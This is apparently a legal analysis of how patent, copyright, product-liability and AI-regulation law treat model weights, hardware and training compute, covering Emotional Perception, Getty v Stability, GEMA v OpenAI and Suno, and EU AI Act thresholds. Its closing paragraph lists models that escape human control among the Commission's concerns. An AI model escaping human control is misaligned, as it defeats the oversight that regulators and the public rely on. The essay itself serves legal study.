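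Only three features failed. One was the animated movement between segments, which Dowell considered merely attractive, and the other two concerned how the gauge showed the centre of the dial. She did not decide whether the invention was obvious, but sent the application back to the examiner, who had not applied *Pozzoli* properly. She suggested that the delay might be the main difference from an earlier Garmin wind gauge.

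A distracted sailor and a moved listener are both in a particular state of mind, so the subjective nature of the benefit cannot fully explain the different results. The better distinction is that distraction has physical consequences, since a sailor who misreads the wind may lose control of the boat, while a listener who gets the wrong song is only disappointed. On this view, the intermediate step depends less on the machine in the claim than on the purpose of the program's output.

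### Objections to the October decision

Lewis Silkin criticises the Hearing Officer for describing a feature-by-feature analysis without visibly carrying it out. The claim lists training on pairs of files, storing reference files, comparing vectors and sending files over a network, but he dealt with all of these in a single conclusion about the output. Lewis Silkin thinks this resembles the contribution test in *Aerotel*. Emotional Perception's representative has made the same complaint, and World IP Review's *UKIPO’s veto of Emotional Perception patent is ‘not good for the economy’* (2026) reports that the company's counsel attacked the UKIPO's "archaic thinking".

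This criticism is fair about the method. The Supreme Court allowed the UKIPO any appropriate way of identifying technical character, but also required it to review each feature's role separately. A fuller analysis may still not have saved the application. The most promising features are those that extract measurable properties from sound or images, since the Enlarged Board has accepted that measurement is technical. But measuring a song's tempo is not new. The company's innovation was to train the network towards human descriptions, and that part is the hardest to connect with a technical problem if the resulting recommendations do not solve one.

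Marks & Clerk's *A Review Of BL O/0894/26 Emotional Perception AI Ltd* (2026) disputes the Hearing Officer's reasoning about subjectivity. It argues that a new process for making a textile with a pleasing texture is patentable, although the pleasure is in the buyer's mind. It adds that researchers could test how well the recommendations work across a population, as they test a drug. It concedes that weaving is plainly a technical process, whereas training a network may be only mathematics, and that European case law supports the Hearing Officer's conclusion.

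The comparison with drugs is also too broad. A publisher could measure how many readers prefer one ending of a novel to another, but that would not make the plot technical. The textile is a stronger example because it shows that a subjective benefit does not count against an invention that works by technical means. The difficulty for Emotional Perception is that its means consisted only of a program and ordinary equipment.

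*AI Patents Post-Emotional Perception* (2026), another Marks & Clerk article, calls the refusal the logical result of following the EPO, which has long rejected subjective or cognitive improvements. To win on appeal, the company would in effect have to persuade British judges to depart from the European case law that the Supreme Court had just adopted.

The company had until 29 October 2026 to appeal, most likely to the High Court. No appeal had become public by late November. On 27 November, the October refusal was still the latest event in the case timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

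### Generic computers in American law

American courts consider hardware when deciding whether a claim is eligible for a patent, and ordinary hardware does not make a claim eligible. US patent law covers any new and useful process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter, but judges have long made exceptions for laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. In 1994 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, reasoned in *In re Alappat* that programming a general-purpose computer creates a new machine, a view close to the European Patent Office's later position.

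The Supreme Court was stricter in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International* in 2014. Alice's patents covered a computerised method of settling financial trades through an intermediary, who lets a trade proceed only if both sides can pay. Under the two-step test the Court applied, a judge decides whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if it is, whether its other elements add an "inventive concept" that turns the idea into something patentable. The Court held the patents invalid because settlement through an intermediary was an old commercial practice and the computer performed only routine functions.

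Justice Thomas, who wrote the opinion, accepted that a computer is a physical machine but thought this could not settle the matter, because an applicant could then claim any principle of the physical or social sciences by adding a computer configured to apply it. The UK's Comptroller had made essentially the same objection, but the British justices considered themselves bound by the words "as such". The US statute has neither those words nor a list of exclusions for them to qualify, so American judges had more freedom to shape the exception around its purpose.

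The Federal Circuit applied *Alice* to machine learning in April 2025, in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox Corp.* Recentive had patented ways of using machine learning to schedule live events and create network maps, which determine what each of a broadcaster's stations shows at a given time. It did not claim to have invented a new kind of machine learning, but argued that the patents were eligible because nobody had applied machine learning to these tasks before and because the model kept improving as it received new data.

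The judges rejected both arguments. They held that repeated training and updating are inherent to machine learning, and that applying an established technique to a new kind of data, or doing a human task faster, does not make an abstract idea patentable. They limited their ruling to patents that apply generic machine learning without disclosing any improvement to the models themselves. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to review the case.

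In August 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) reminded examiners not to treat a claim as a mental process if a human mind could not practically carry it out. In September, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, an appeals panel that included the USPTO's director, John Squires, considered a method of training a model on new tasks without losing its ability to perform earlier ones. The panel held that the method was eligible subject matter because it improved the model itself. The claims remained rejected as obvious, and the panel remarked that obviousness and the other ordinary requirements were the proper tools for limiting patents. The USPTO made the decision a precedent for its own staff in November and revised its examination manual to match in December. The Federal Circuit is not bound by the USPTO's decisions or guidance.

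The two systems have therefore moved closer in practice than their tests suggest. In both, a developer does best by showing that training makes the model or the machine work better, and worst by relying on a new use for a known technique. Emotional Perception's claim falls in between, since it sets out a specific training method but points to a benefit in the recommendations. FLIR's invention fared well in both countries. One of the American applications FLIR relied on had already become a US patent, according to the British decision, UKIPO's *BL O/0673/26* (2026).

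### Whether the argument can support duties on AI

An advocate of regulation might see the British ruling as a precedent. They might argue that if running on hardware gives a neural network technical character in patent law, it could perhaps also provide the legal basis for regulating the network.

The main obstacle is that the test determines only whether someone may seek a monopoly, and the worst outcome for the applicant is a refusal. A developer who never applies for a patent never encounters the test. Applying creates no duty to test a model, report on it or keep it secure, whatever the examiner decides. Patents do oblige other people not to use the invention without permission, but that obligation arises from the grant of the patent and protects its owner, not the public.

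Technical character also depends on how a patent claim is worded, not on the system in use. Suppose a company drafts two patent claims for its music service. One lists the database, the network connection and the user's phone, while the other sets out only the calculations. The first counts as an invention and the second probably does not, although the service is the same. A safety regulator needs a test based on the service itself, so that the company cannot change the result by rewording a sentence.

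Even if a legislature turned the test into a rule about systems, the rule would exclude almost no software, because every payroll program and computer game runs on hardware, just as every deployed model does. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as "machine-based", but that word alone would cover all software. The rest of the definition, particularly the requirement that the system infer from its input how to generate outputs, separates AI from other programs.

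The intermediate step is more selective, but it selects for technical effect rather than potential harm. The bank's lending network in the August hearing is hard to patent because deciding on loans is a business matter. Yet the AI Act generally treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, because a wrong or biased decision can do serious harm. Effects on emotions counted for nothing in the October decision, but they are another reason lawmakers worry about AI. A rule that imposed duties only on programs with a technical effect would cover FLIR's wind gauge and could miss the lending system.

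The ruling that a trained network is a "program for a computer" could matter more outside patent law. Many statutes regulate programs or software, and developers might argue that these statutes do not cover weights, because no human wrote them or because they are only numbers. In the patent context, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that no human wrote them, and it made no exception for weights built into a chip. If judges took the same approach to other statutes, a developer could not avoid a duty attached to software by running the model on different hardware.

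This extension is an inference from the judgment, which interprets only the patent legislation. Judges read a word in light of the statute that contains it, so "program" may have a different meaning in another statute. The justices chose a broad meaning where the hardware test greatly reduced its consequences. A judge deciding whether a criminal offence or a licensing duty applies might be more cautious, since a broad meaning would directly increase someone's liability.

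Some statutes do not allow the inference. The UK and EU export control lists of dual-use goods (items with both civilian and military uses) define a program as a "sequence of instructions" executable by an electronic computer. This is close to the definition that Emotional Perception proposed and the justices rejected for patents. A judge would have to apply the definition in the export rules, and could reasonably doubt whether a table of weights is a sequence of instructions.

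In other statutes the classification makes no difference. Although the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leaves "computer" and "program" undefined, which would give the Supreme Court's reasoning some scope, its basic offence is unauthorised access to "any program or data" held in a computer. Someone who breaks into a company's server to copy a model commits that offence whether the weights are a program, data or both.

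The holding matters most where a statute treats programs and data differently without defining either closely. The clearest UK example is copyright law, which protects computer programs under separate rules. A developer who says that its weights are a program would also have to show that they are the kind of work copyright protects.

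## When the law looks for a physical copy, product or place

Developers encounter copyright law more often as defendants than as owners, because they train models on other people's photographs, songs and writing. For most of copyright's history a copy was a physical object, such as a book or a record. Product liability law also developed around manufactured goods, and courts traditionally dealt with acts in their own country. Model weights do not fit these ideas well. A user can download a model without receiving a physical object, or use it over the internet without receiving the file, and a developer can train it in one country for customers in another. European legislators and British judges have largely stopped requiring a physical object, but some cases still depend on where the servers are.

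### Weights as an infringing copy

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the British company Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions and was trained partly on pictures from Getty's websites. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had dropped most of its copyright claims, leaving one for secondary infringement, which means dealing in infringing copies rather than making them. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of Justice rejected that claim in November 2025 in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025).

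Under sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a business infringes copyright if it imports, sells or distributes an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Section 27 extends this to articles made abroad if making them in the UK would have been an infringement. Getty argued that the model's weights were such an article. Stability had copied Getty's photographs to train the model, and people in the UK had then downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

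Stability replied that an article must be a tangible object, but Smith disagreed (paragraphs 567 to 591). She thought "article" had no clear meaning on its own and got it from the phrase "infringing copy". Section 17 of the Act defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means". In 1988 that meant floppy disks and magnetic tape, but British judges generally apply a statute to technology that arrives after Parliament passed it, so the phrase now covers cloud storage too. A file in the cloud can therefore be an infringing copy, and so an article. Otherwise, Smith reasoned, authors would lose this protection whenever someone copied their work electronically and then dealt in the copy electronically.

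The judge's account of the technology is weaker than her conclusion. She described the cloud as having "no physical instantiation", but her judgment records that Stability kept the training images on Amazon's servers and loaded temporary copies into the memory of the chips that did the training (paragraph 556). Cloud storage is physical, just as a floppy disk is. But a person who distributes a file over the internet no longer hands over the device that holds it, and that is reason enough not to make liability depend on the device.

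Stability succeeded with its other defence, which was that an infringing copy has to be a copy and the weights had never contained any of Getty's photographs. Getty accepted that they had not, but said this was irrelevant because section 27 refers only to how the article was made. It relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case in which Mr Justice Laddie held that a memory chip was an infringing copy even though it held Sony's data for only a fraction of a second. Smith concluded from the same case that the chip was an infringing copy only while it held the data, and that an article that has never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy (paragraphs 597 to 600).

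She relied on expert evidence about what the weights hold. During training, Stability's engineers added random noise to each image and adjusted the weights so that the network became better at predicting the noise. Any one image had little influence on the final weights. One of the training datasets took up about 220 terabytes, while the weights file for the early versions took up 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less.

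The weights are too small to hold all the training images, but they could still hold some. Experts on both sides agreed that networks can memorise individual pictures, mainly ones that appear many times in the training data, and that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to some it was trained on. Getty offered no evidence that this had happened to any of its photographs, so the judgment covers only models not shown to contain the work in question. On Smith's reasoning, weights that had memorised a photograph could well be an infringing copy, because she accepted that an article can be intangible and that storage in any medium counts as copying.

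In December 2025 the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she considered the meaning of "infringing copy" a novel point on which reasonable lawyers may differ, and one that could affect software in general. Pinsent Masons reported in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) that the Court of Appeal hearing was due the week the article was published.

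### Lyrics stored as probabilities

A week after the Getty judgment, the Munich regional court (Landgericht, or LG, München I) decided a case in which the claimant did have evidence of memorisation. The official text is LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). GEMA, which manages rights for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over nine song lyrics. Both sides accepted that the lyrics had been in the training data. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were, and made sure that it did not search the web. It answered with lyrics close to the originals.

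The judges held that a model has memorised a text if a simple question makes it produce a match to the original (paragraphs 168 to 173). German law defines a reproduction as a physical fixing of a work that lets people perceive it directly or indirectly. The judges found that the lyrics were physically fixed in the model's parameters, and indirectly perceptible because a user can call them up with a question (paragraph 181). They counted as reproductions even though nobody could point to a separate block of data holding a particular song (paragraphs 184 and 185). According to the law firm CMS, the ruling means that lyrics that exist only as probability values spread across many parameters are still reproductions if the model can render them recognisably.

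OpenAI also relied on an exception that allows copying works for text and data mining, which means automatically analysing large collections to find patterns. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the judges applied it to the copies developers make when assembling a dataset, but not to the training itself.

In London, Smith dropped the physical requirement, but Getty still lost because the weights contained none of its work. The Munich court kept the requirement, and GEMA won because the judges regarded the numbers in a model as physical enough. Both results depended on what the weights contained, and the type of machine holding them was irrelevant.

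German scholars are divided about the ruling. Förster (2026) cites Hofmann, who finds it convincing at its core, and Peukert, who objects that the parameters represent no particular work. Peukert is right about any single weight, which affects the answers to many unrelated questions. But a compressed music file does not look like a song either, and it is still a copy because a standard procedure recovers the song from it. The better test is how reliably the model reproduces the work and how much of it the user has to supply. If a user types half of a verse and the model completes it, the answer is weak evidence that the weights contain the verse. By this test, the model's answers to GEMA's one-line questions were strong evidence.

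GEMA's evidence in a later case was less clear-cut. In July 2026 the same chamber ruled against Suno, an American company whose service generates music on request, over six pieces including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". LG München I (2026) records that GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, title and style, and that they entered the same request 176 times for one song and 124 times for another. GEMA then presented the outputs that showed the infringement most strikingly, although it maintained that the others infringed as well. Choosing the best of 176 attempts weakens the inference that the weights hold the song. But the claim concerned the music rather than the lyrics, and the requests contained no melody or harmony, so these could not have come from GEMA's input.

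Judge Elke Schwager, who presided over both cases, explained that if a song goes into training and comes out recognisable, its copyright cannot disappear in between, according to dpa-AFX's *Münchner Gericht schützt Musiker gegen KI-Nutzung*. Neither ruling is final. OpenAI's case has gone to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and Suno was considering an appeal at the time of its ruling.

Liability for a model's answers could make the dispute about weights less important. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's top court, in an opinion, raised the possibility of holding Google responsible when its Gemini model's answers infringe copyright. A claimant who can sue over an answer does not have to prove what the model contains. The remedies differ, however, because a developer can stop infringing answers by filtering them, whereas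 an order against the copy in the model may require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

### Software as a product

In many countries, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. This strict liability applies only to products, so people harmed by software long had reason to argue that software was a product. Sales law raised the similar question of whether software counted as "goods", and judges tended to answer it by looking at whether the software came on a disk.

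In *Advent Systems v. Unisys*, a 1991 case, an American appeals court compared a program to music on a compact disc and held that it became goods once it was on a disk or another medium. This approach could produce odd results, as in *St Albans v ICL*, a 1996 case in the English Court of Appeal. Faulty software had led a council to overestimate its population and set a local tax too low. The council won on its contract, but Sir Iain Glidewell also considered whether it had bought goods. He thought that a disk carrying a defective program would be goods, just as a car repair manual with wrong instructions would be, but that the program by itself would not. Because the supplier's employee had loaded the program from a disk and kept the disk, Glidewell concluded that the council had received no goods.

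Downloads made this distinction hard to defend. In *Software Incubator v Computer Associates*, the Court of Appeal held in 2018 that software delivered electronically was not goods under the rules that protect commercial agents. In the same case, the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2021 that supplying software electronically with a perpetual licence did count as a sale of goods under those rules.

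The EU has settled by legislation that its product liability rules cover software. Its 1985 directive defined a product as any movable thing, plus electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether that included software. Directive 2024/2853 replaces it for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Article 4 of the new directive lists software as a product. Under recital 13, this applies whether the software is stored on a device, accessed through a network or provided as a service, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Products already on the market by that date stay under the 1985 rules, but if an update or a system's own continued learning substantially modifies a product, the recitals treat the modified version as newly supplied.

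The law still distinguishes software from information. The same recital excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books, and "mere source code". This exclusion follows a 2021 decision of the Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction, but the Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the mistake was in the advice, not in the physical newspaper.

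The directive does not make clear whether a company would be liable if its chatbot gave the same advice. The company could argue that its customer received only information. The injured person could answer that the program's function is to produce advice, so bad advice is a malfunction, like a wrong figure from a medical calculator. The second argument seems stronger, since the directive covers software because running it can cause harm, but national judges will have to decide. They will also have to decide whether a bare file of weights is closer to software or to source code. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its own product is liable for any defects the software causes.

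The directive also lets people claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It excludes purely financial loss and discrimination, so it does not cover a wrongly refused loan.

The UK, which has left the EU, still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines a product as goods or electricity. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives people who pay for "digital content" rights against the trader that supplied it, but does not impose strict liability on the developer.

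### Chatbots in American product law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, but judges often consult the American Law Institute's Restatement, which defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially. Other things count if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Software can fall outside this definition, as it did in *Rodgers v. Christie*, a 2020 case in a federal appeals court. New Jersey courts used a statistical tool to estimate whether defendants would reoffend if released before trial. After a released man killed her son, June Rodgers sued over the tool as a defective product. The appeals court held that the tool was not a product, partly because its makers did not distribute it commercially and partly because the information and recommendations it gave judges were nothing like tangible property.

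Trial judges have since assessed software feature by feature. In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, considered claims that social media platforms had harmed children. She asked whether each allegedly defective feature resembled a feature of a physical object, and refused to decide whether a platform as a whole was a product. She found that faulty parental controls resembled faulty child locks on physical goods.

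In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, applied a similar distinction to a chatbot. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, died by suicide. Conway held that the Character.AI app was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check is a defect in the app, but a cruel sentence is harder to classify because the model's design and training produced it. Her decision only allowed the claims to proceed. Character Technologies and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no appeal on the point.

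None of these judges asked whether the user had received a disk. The American dispute has moved from the physical medium to the distinction between a device and a message, which the European recital also makes. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products.

### Where training and use take place

The location of machines has been harder to disregard, because copyright is territorial and each country's law governs copying within that country. Getty's most direct complaint was originally that Stability had infringed UK copyright by training on its photographs. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that some of Stability's staff and contractors worked in the UK, so copying there was quite possible. However, Stability kept limited records, and its witnesses testified that all the training had run on cloud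 servers outside the UK and that nobody had needed to download the datasets to British machines. Getty abandoned the claim. Smith formally dismissed it, and had the order state that Getty had withdrawn it, so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on the merits.

Whether someone using the finished model had imported it also depended on location. Smith found that each download of the weights to a computer in the UK was an importation. Customers of DreamStudio, Stability's hosted service, used the same kind of model on servers abroad and imported nothing. She added that remote software services could never lead to secondary infringement (paragraph 604). So even if Getty wins its appeal, these provisions will not cover a developer that keeps its weights on foreign servers and sells access, though they may cover one that publishes its weights.

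A developer does not always choose where its model is stored. Suno trained its model in the United States and runs its website from there, but it used an outside company's edge servers, which keep data close to users to shorten delays. The Munich judges found that a copy of the model was stored on such servers in Germany and ordered Suno to stop reproducing the songs there as model parameters. GEMA argued that even if Suno had not picked the region, it had at least accepted the risk that a copy would be stored there.

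The same judges also ruled on the training done in the United States. According to the court's announcement, published by the German software company DATEV, a special rule for collecting societies gave them jurisdiction over infringements abroad. They applied American law to the training and rejected Suno's defence of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. An ordinary photographer or publisher could not use the rule for collecting societies, so most claimants still face Getty's problem with foreign training.

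The earlier order against OpenAI does not specify a territory. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes it as a ban on storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. That is probably its practical effect, because the claim relied on German copyright and OpenAI kept its models on servers in several European countries, including Germany. OpenAI could in principle move the German copy to another country, but it would then be subject to that country's law.

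The Delhi High Court has given less weight to where servers are located. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI there for training on its reports, and OpenAI replied that it had done the training abroad. According to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), the judge held in July 2026 that storage on American servers was only the "terminal link" in a chain that began with access to ANI's articles in India and ended with answers to Indian users. Otherwise, companies could evade Indian law by moving storage abroad. The judge nevertheless refused to restrict OpenAI while the case continues. Mint's *OpenAI Challenges Delhi High Court Ruling On India's Copyright Law* (2026) reports that the judge provisionally regarded training as fair dealing, a permitted use. It also reports that OpenAI appealed against the territorial part of the ruling on 21 November, with a hearing set for 5 December. OpenAI's argument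 has some force, since reading a web page in India does not infringe copyright, and the copying that might infringe happened abroad.

### Duties tied to a market

The EU's AI Act avoids the problem by attaching duties to the sale or supply of a model instead of its training. Under Article 2, the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model (one able to perform a wide range of tasks) on the EU market, wherever that provider is established. Recital 97 lists software interfaces, direct downloads and physical copies among the ways to do this. A company that trains in Texas and serves European customers from Virginia is covered. For complete AI systems, Article 2 also covers foreign providers and business users if the system's output is used in the EU.

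Recital 106 applies this approach to copyright. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright owners' objections to text and data mining. According to the recital, a provider must meet this requirement wherever the copying for its training took place, so that companies can't gain an advantage in Europe by training under laxer rules elsewhere. This addresses the gap that defeated Getty's training claim.

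The EU's AI Act is only a partial remedy for copying done abroad. A recital helps judges interpret a regulation but cannot create a duty by itself, and Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, not a licence for each work. That law does not prohibit copying in Texas, so a provider could argue that its policy need not cover training there. The Act also gives a photographer no right to compensation. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a provider or require it to withdraw a model from the market. Withdrawal works for a hosted model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

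The American CLOUD Act of 2018 made a provider's control of data, rather than the data's location, decide whether the provider must hand it over. In 2013 federal investigators had obtained a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer, which the company stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the statute behind the warrant did not reach data stored abroad. The result therefore depended on Microsoft's storage practices, since the company generally kept emails in a data centre near the country the customer had named when signing up. A location test suited Google's system even less, because Google moved customers' data between countries automatically and sometimes split a single file among several of them, as a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania heard in 2017.

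After the US Supreme Court heard the government's appeal against Microsoft, Congress changed the law to require service providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. The Court then dismissed the case as moot. Providers can still face conflicting duties, because European data protection law restricts transfers ordered by foreign courts.

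The CLOUD Act is about evidence for criminal investigations and imposes no duties concerning the design or safety of models. But a legislature could use the same technique for weights by requiring whoever controls a model to secure it or report on it, and moving the file to another country would not end the duty. Like the market rule, this works best for companies that don't release their weights. Export rules instead apply to certain American chips as they move from country to country, whoever owns them.

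### "Machine-based" systems

The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes one hardware element. Article 3 defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Recital 12 explains only that "machine-based" refers to the fact that AI systems run on machines. The EU took the wording of the definition largely from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members agreed a similar one in 2019 and revised it in 2023.

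The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition describe a machine as including hardware, such as processors, memory and network equipment, and software, such as code and operating systems. They state that all AI systems are machine-based, and they apply that term to quantum computers and to biological or organic systems that can compute. This is at least as broad as the UK Supreme Court's definition of a computer in patent law, which covers any machine that performs computations.

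Read this way, the element excludes almost nothing except work done by hand, such as a panel of officials scoring applications with a printed rulebook. The guidelines do exclude some software, but on other grounds, mainly that it does not infer in the required sense. Their examples include database sorting, a chess program that follows fixed rules of thumb, and a forecast that repeats a historical average.

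The term "machine-based" could matter in one situation, when a model is not running. Weights on a disk do not infer anything, and under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a model is not an AI system until someone adds further components, such as a user interface. If the Act had applied only to machine-based systems, a developer that merely published weights might have escaped it. The legislators dealt with this by regulating general-purpose models separately, under a definition based on the range of tasks a model can perform, with no mention of machines. The heaviest duties on those models depend on training compute. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", so a model can qualify without being machine-based.

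## Training compute as the trigger for a developer's duties

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. These duties fall on the developer, not the companies that own the chips. The developer calculates the total itself, often before training begins.

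### From chips to a threshold

Suppose a developer applies the Commission's formula, *C = N × H × U × L*, to rented chips that can perform 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. The chips achieve 35 percent of that speed, and the run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip then performs

10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 operations,

and the legal result depends on how many chips the developer rents.

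| Chips | Training compute in 90 days | EU threshold (10^25) | State threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 9.5 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 10,000 | 2.7 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 100,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

With 10,000 chips, the developer passes the EU threshold after 33 days, but would need 331 days to pass the American one.

Whether a training run passes the EU threshold of 10^25 operations can depend on the share of peak speed its chips reach, which is usually 20 to 60 percent. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips pass the threshold anywhere in that range, but 5,000 chips may not. The 5,000 chips perform 1.4 × 10^25 operations at 35 percent of peak speed, and only 7.8 × 10^24 at 20 percent. A developer close to the threshold therefore can't tell from its rental contract alone which side it is on.

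### How the AI Act classifies a model

The AI Act has two tiers of general-purpose models. The lower tier is defined by a model's ability to competently perform a wide range of tasks, with no compute threshold. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion weights on a large dataset. The threshold is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech does not qualify because it can do only one thing, while an unusually versatile model qualifies even if its training took less than 10^23 FLOP.

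The upper tier consists of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51(1), a model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

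Passing 10^25 floating-point operations shifts the burden of proof to the provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market, but does not by itself prove that the model is dangerous or even among the best. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The criteria for designation, listed in Annex XIII (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), include the number of weights, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, and training compute, which the Commission may also estimate from cost, time or energy use. From six months after a designation, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider.

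Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Nine months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still gave the figure as 10^25 in late November 2026.

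### What counts towards the total

The Act counts "cumulative" compute, which under Recital 111 includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data that another model has produced). The Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it should count the compute used to generate all 100. If it starts from existing weights, or merges several sets of weights, it should also count the compute that produced them.

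The Commission leaves out several other kinds of compute:

- tests of the finished model, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour;
- exploratory research and failed experiments whose only product is what the engineers learned;
- synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- auxiliary models, such as reward models that score another model's answers during training;
- the training of a larger "parent" model in distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs.

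These rules can decide whether a model passes the threshold. The developer with 3,500 chips finishes its main run at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If it used another 10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data for the same model, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply. Using the same amount for safety tests would not change the total. Excluding safety tests is sensible, since developers should not have to worry that more testing will bring more regulation. Leaving out the parent model's training compute is harder to justify, because a distilled model can have much of its parent's ability.

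Compute used after the main training run also counts. The Commission treats everything the provider later does to the model, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider that starts below 10^25 operations therefore has to keep a running total, and prolonged fine-tuning could move an existing product into the upper tier.

American laws count compute slightly differently. California includes both integer and floating-point operations, whereas the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. California's definition covers the original training run and later modifications but does not mention synthetic data. The same model can therefore have different compute totals under the two laws.

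### Notification and rebuttal

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model passes the threshold or after it becomes known that the model will. The second condition matters more in practice because developers reserve chips long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts. The developer with 10,000 chips must notify once it knows from its plans that it will pass 10^25, and can't wait until the 33rd day of training. In the notice, the developer gives the estimated total to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at that figure.

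The Commission's 30 percent margin for estimates matters most near the threshold. A developer could honestly estimate 8 × 10^24, use 1.04 × 10^25, and still be within the margin. The guidelines do not specify how the margin applies in such a case, but the presumption depends on the actual total, so a cautious developer would notify the Commission anyway.

A provider can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to supply evidence, such as benchmark scores or, if training isn't finished, forecasts of them. The Commission also advises it to describe the model's structure, size and training data. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice, so a provider whose model was trained with 2.7 × 10^25 operations should find it easier to argue for an exception as other developers' models improve. The Commission also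 considers how far the total exceeds the threshold.

The European Commission considers a dangerous model to pose a systemic risk even if it has good safeguards, so a provider can't rely on them to avoid the duties that apply to such models. The safeguards are instead part of how the provider meets those duties. This position is strict, but otherwise a company could avoid supervision by promising to act responsibly.

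Raising these arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the European Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. A provider that never notifies can face a fine, and the Commission can designate the model anyway. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

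### The duties that follow

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists dangers that concern the Commission, including cyberattacks, manipulation of the public, models that escape human control, violations of fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

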